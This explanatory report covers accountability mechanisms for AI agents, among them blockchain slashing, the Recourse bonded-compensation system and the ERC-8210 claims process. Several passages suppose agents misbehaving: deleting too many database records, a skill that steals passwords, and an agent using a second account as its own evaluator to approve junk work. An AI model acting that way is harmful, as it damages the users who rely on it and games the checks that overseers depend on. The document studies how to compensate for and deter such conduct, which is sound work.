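Proof-of-stake blockchains can penalize validators automatically when the evidence of a fault is clear. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) surveyed the largest of these networks and a few others, and found two main kinds of fault. A validator can send conflicting information, such as by signing two blocks for the same position, or it can fail to take part, usually because it is offline.

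Software can detect both kinds of breach from the network's own records without considering motive, which is why Ankr lost money over a maintenance error. Alston and colleagues argue that a rule requiring proof of malice would be hard to enforce because attackers hide their intentions.

Among the 75 networks that take a percentage of the stake for double signing, 63 take 4–6%. Penalties for being offline are much lower, at no more than 0.25% of the stake on 65 of 79 networks. On three-fifths of the networks studied, a validator with the minimum stake would lose about $52 or less for double signing, while the largest penalty was $375,600. Cardano, one of the major networks, has no automatic penalties for validators.

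On a network called Q, people who have applied for the role, often under their real names, can propose a penalty and decide its size. The other networks rely almost entirely on rules fixed in advance.

A skill marketplace could automate a few penalties in the same way. If an author signs two different packages with the same version number, the signatures prove it without anyone judging the code. A program could also check whether a tool server is online, but neither check would catch a skill that steals passwords.

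Alston and colleagues expect automatic penalties to become useful for AI agents, but they say it can be hard to tell afterwards whether an agent broke a rule or used its discretion reasonably. People give agents that discretion because they can't write a rule for every situation.

### Repairing the damage before paying for it

The email promise pays a fixed sum even if the user lost nothing. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system that tries to match the payment to the damage. It covers actions whose harm can be partly repaired and whose remaining loss can then be measured. Before the agent acts, its author registers what it may change, how to repair a mistake, how to measure any remaining loss and the most that the bond will pay.

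Suppose an agent deletes too many records from a shop's database. Recourse first restores a backup. If 300 records are still missing and the shop was offline for 30 minutes, a contract that pays $2 per missing record and $5 per minute offline would give the shop $750. The paper's sample contract also pays for lost records and downtime, up to $1,000.

Recourse leaves fully reversible mistakes to ordinary repair tools. It excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, because nobody can reliably repair these harms or limit the loss in advance. So it could compensate for a careless deletion but not for stolen passwords.

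A claim can avoid arbitration only if its evidence doesn't depend on the author's word. Anyone must be able to check the evidence from public records, or an independent company, such as the database host, must sign it. Bindschaedler and colleagues built working versions for databases, code repositories and cloud settings, but they ran everything on one machine. Their own software signed the evidence, so under their rules the claims would have gone to arbitration.

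In simulations, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repair. An ordinary company holding the money in escrow did equally well under the same payout rule. The advantage of using a blockchain instead is that no company can refuse to hand over the money.

Compensation also accounts for only part of the headline improvement. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payments accounted for 1,198 units of that reduction, and the other 1,332 came from allowing fewer harmful actions.

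Claims that qualify for automatic payment are paid unless someone objects in time. In the simulation, losses rose about fivefold when some claims were inflated and nobody challenged them. An author whose own bond is at stake has a good reason to object. A voucher who funded the bond would have to check claims too, because the author and the customer could invent a loss together and split the payout.

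Outside watchers may not help much. Suppose a successful challenge earns $100 and checking a claim costs $20. If 5% of claims are false, a watcher earns an average of $5 per check, for a net loss of $15. Checking would be profitable only if more than 20% of claims were false.

### When somebody has to judge

Ethereum's ERC-8004 suggests several ways to check an agent's work, including rerunning the job and using cryptography to prove which model produced an answer. These methods can show that a program ran as described, but not that the user allowed what it did. Rerunning the job is also unreliable when an agent gives a different answer each time. Verifiable agent insurance avoids that problem by rerunning the rule on a fixed log instead of rerunning the agent.

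Another option is to let the holders of a cryptocurrency vote on claims, usually with more votes for larger holdings. Many people can take part, but few have a reason to study a small claim, and a rich party can buy influence. Suppose the tokens used in a vote are worth $1 million. Borrowing half of them for a week at 5% annual interest would cost about $480, far less than the $10,000 claim they could decide. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention an even cheaper method, the flash loan, which lets an attacker borrow the tokens only for the moment of the vote.

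Arbitration panels can consider evidence that can't be checked with a simple rule. Recourse sends disputed claims to a system like Kleros, which selects jurors partly by how much they have staked and makes the losing side cover the winner's fees. The fee rule discourages frivolous disputes, but a user who lost $50 may not want to risk a large fee on the jurors' opinion.

AI panels would be cheaper. *ERC-8033* (Parikh and Ross, 2025) proposes a standard way for councils of AI agents to answer questions and arbitrate. But in the ClawsBench labels, three leading models voting together missed four of the five violations that people found. A panel that performed like this would reject most valid claims, though the sample is small and the people disagreed among themselves before settling on an answer.

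Under *ERC-8210*, the draft standard for guaranteeing agents' work, an agent locks its own money against one job and names a beneficiary. The beneficiary can claim if the agent doesn't deliver, if someone formally disputes the evaluator's decision, or if the agent causes a payment to fail after the job is complete. A "claims resolver" then approves or rejects the claim. The draft leaves open who the resolver is, so it could be a person, a company or a panel.

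In the discussion of the draft, its author suggested that the first resolvers stake at least five times the largest claim they may decide. A resolver for $10,000 claims would have to lock up $50,000, which costs $2,500 a year at 5% interest, or $100 per claim if it decides 25 claims a year. The stake deters corruption only if somebody else can prove that the resolver decided wrongly, which requires a second adjudicator.

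Developers of a related project have tried staking for evaluators, who decide whether a job is finished. They proposed that when an evaluator loses its stake for a bad decision, the affected client should be able to use the loss as automatic proof for a claim. In the discussion of the job standard by Crapis and colleagues, the person who wrote ERC-8210 replied that resolvers should decide how much weight to give the loss, because different systems slash stakes for different reasons. In April 2026, the evaluator project had only two evaluators on its test network, both controlled by its developers.

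Collusion between the agent and the evaluator is harder to deal with. Under the standard by Crapis and colleagues, an agent could take a $10,000 job, deliver junk and use a second account to act as the evaluator and approve it. The public record would show a successful job, and under the original ERC-8210 rules the client would have no formal dispute to base a claim on.

A revised draft of *ERC-8210*, still in progress in July 2026, adds cover for this kind of collusion. The client could submit evidence that the two accounts are linked, such as shared funding or similar creation dates. A service that finds no relevant data would have to report zero confidence, so an account wouldn't count as suspicious merely for being new. An attacker could still avoid detection by funding the accounts separately and letting them age.

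The revision also doesn't protect agents from dishonest clients. The job standard allows a client to act as its own evaluator, so a dishonest client can reject good work and get its money back. The agent then has no claim, because the only money locked under ERC-8210 is its own. A participant in the discussion argued that the draft should at least state who may file a claim. Covering this case would require the client or the evaluator to lock up money too.
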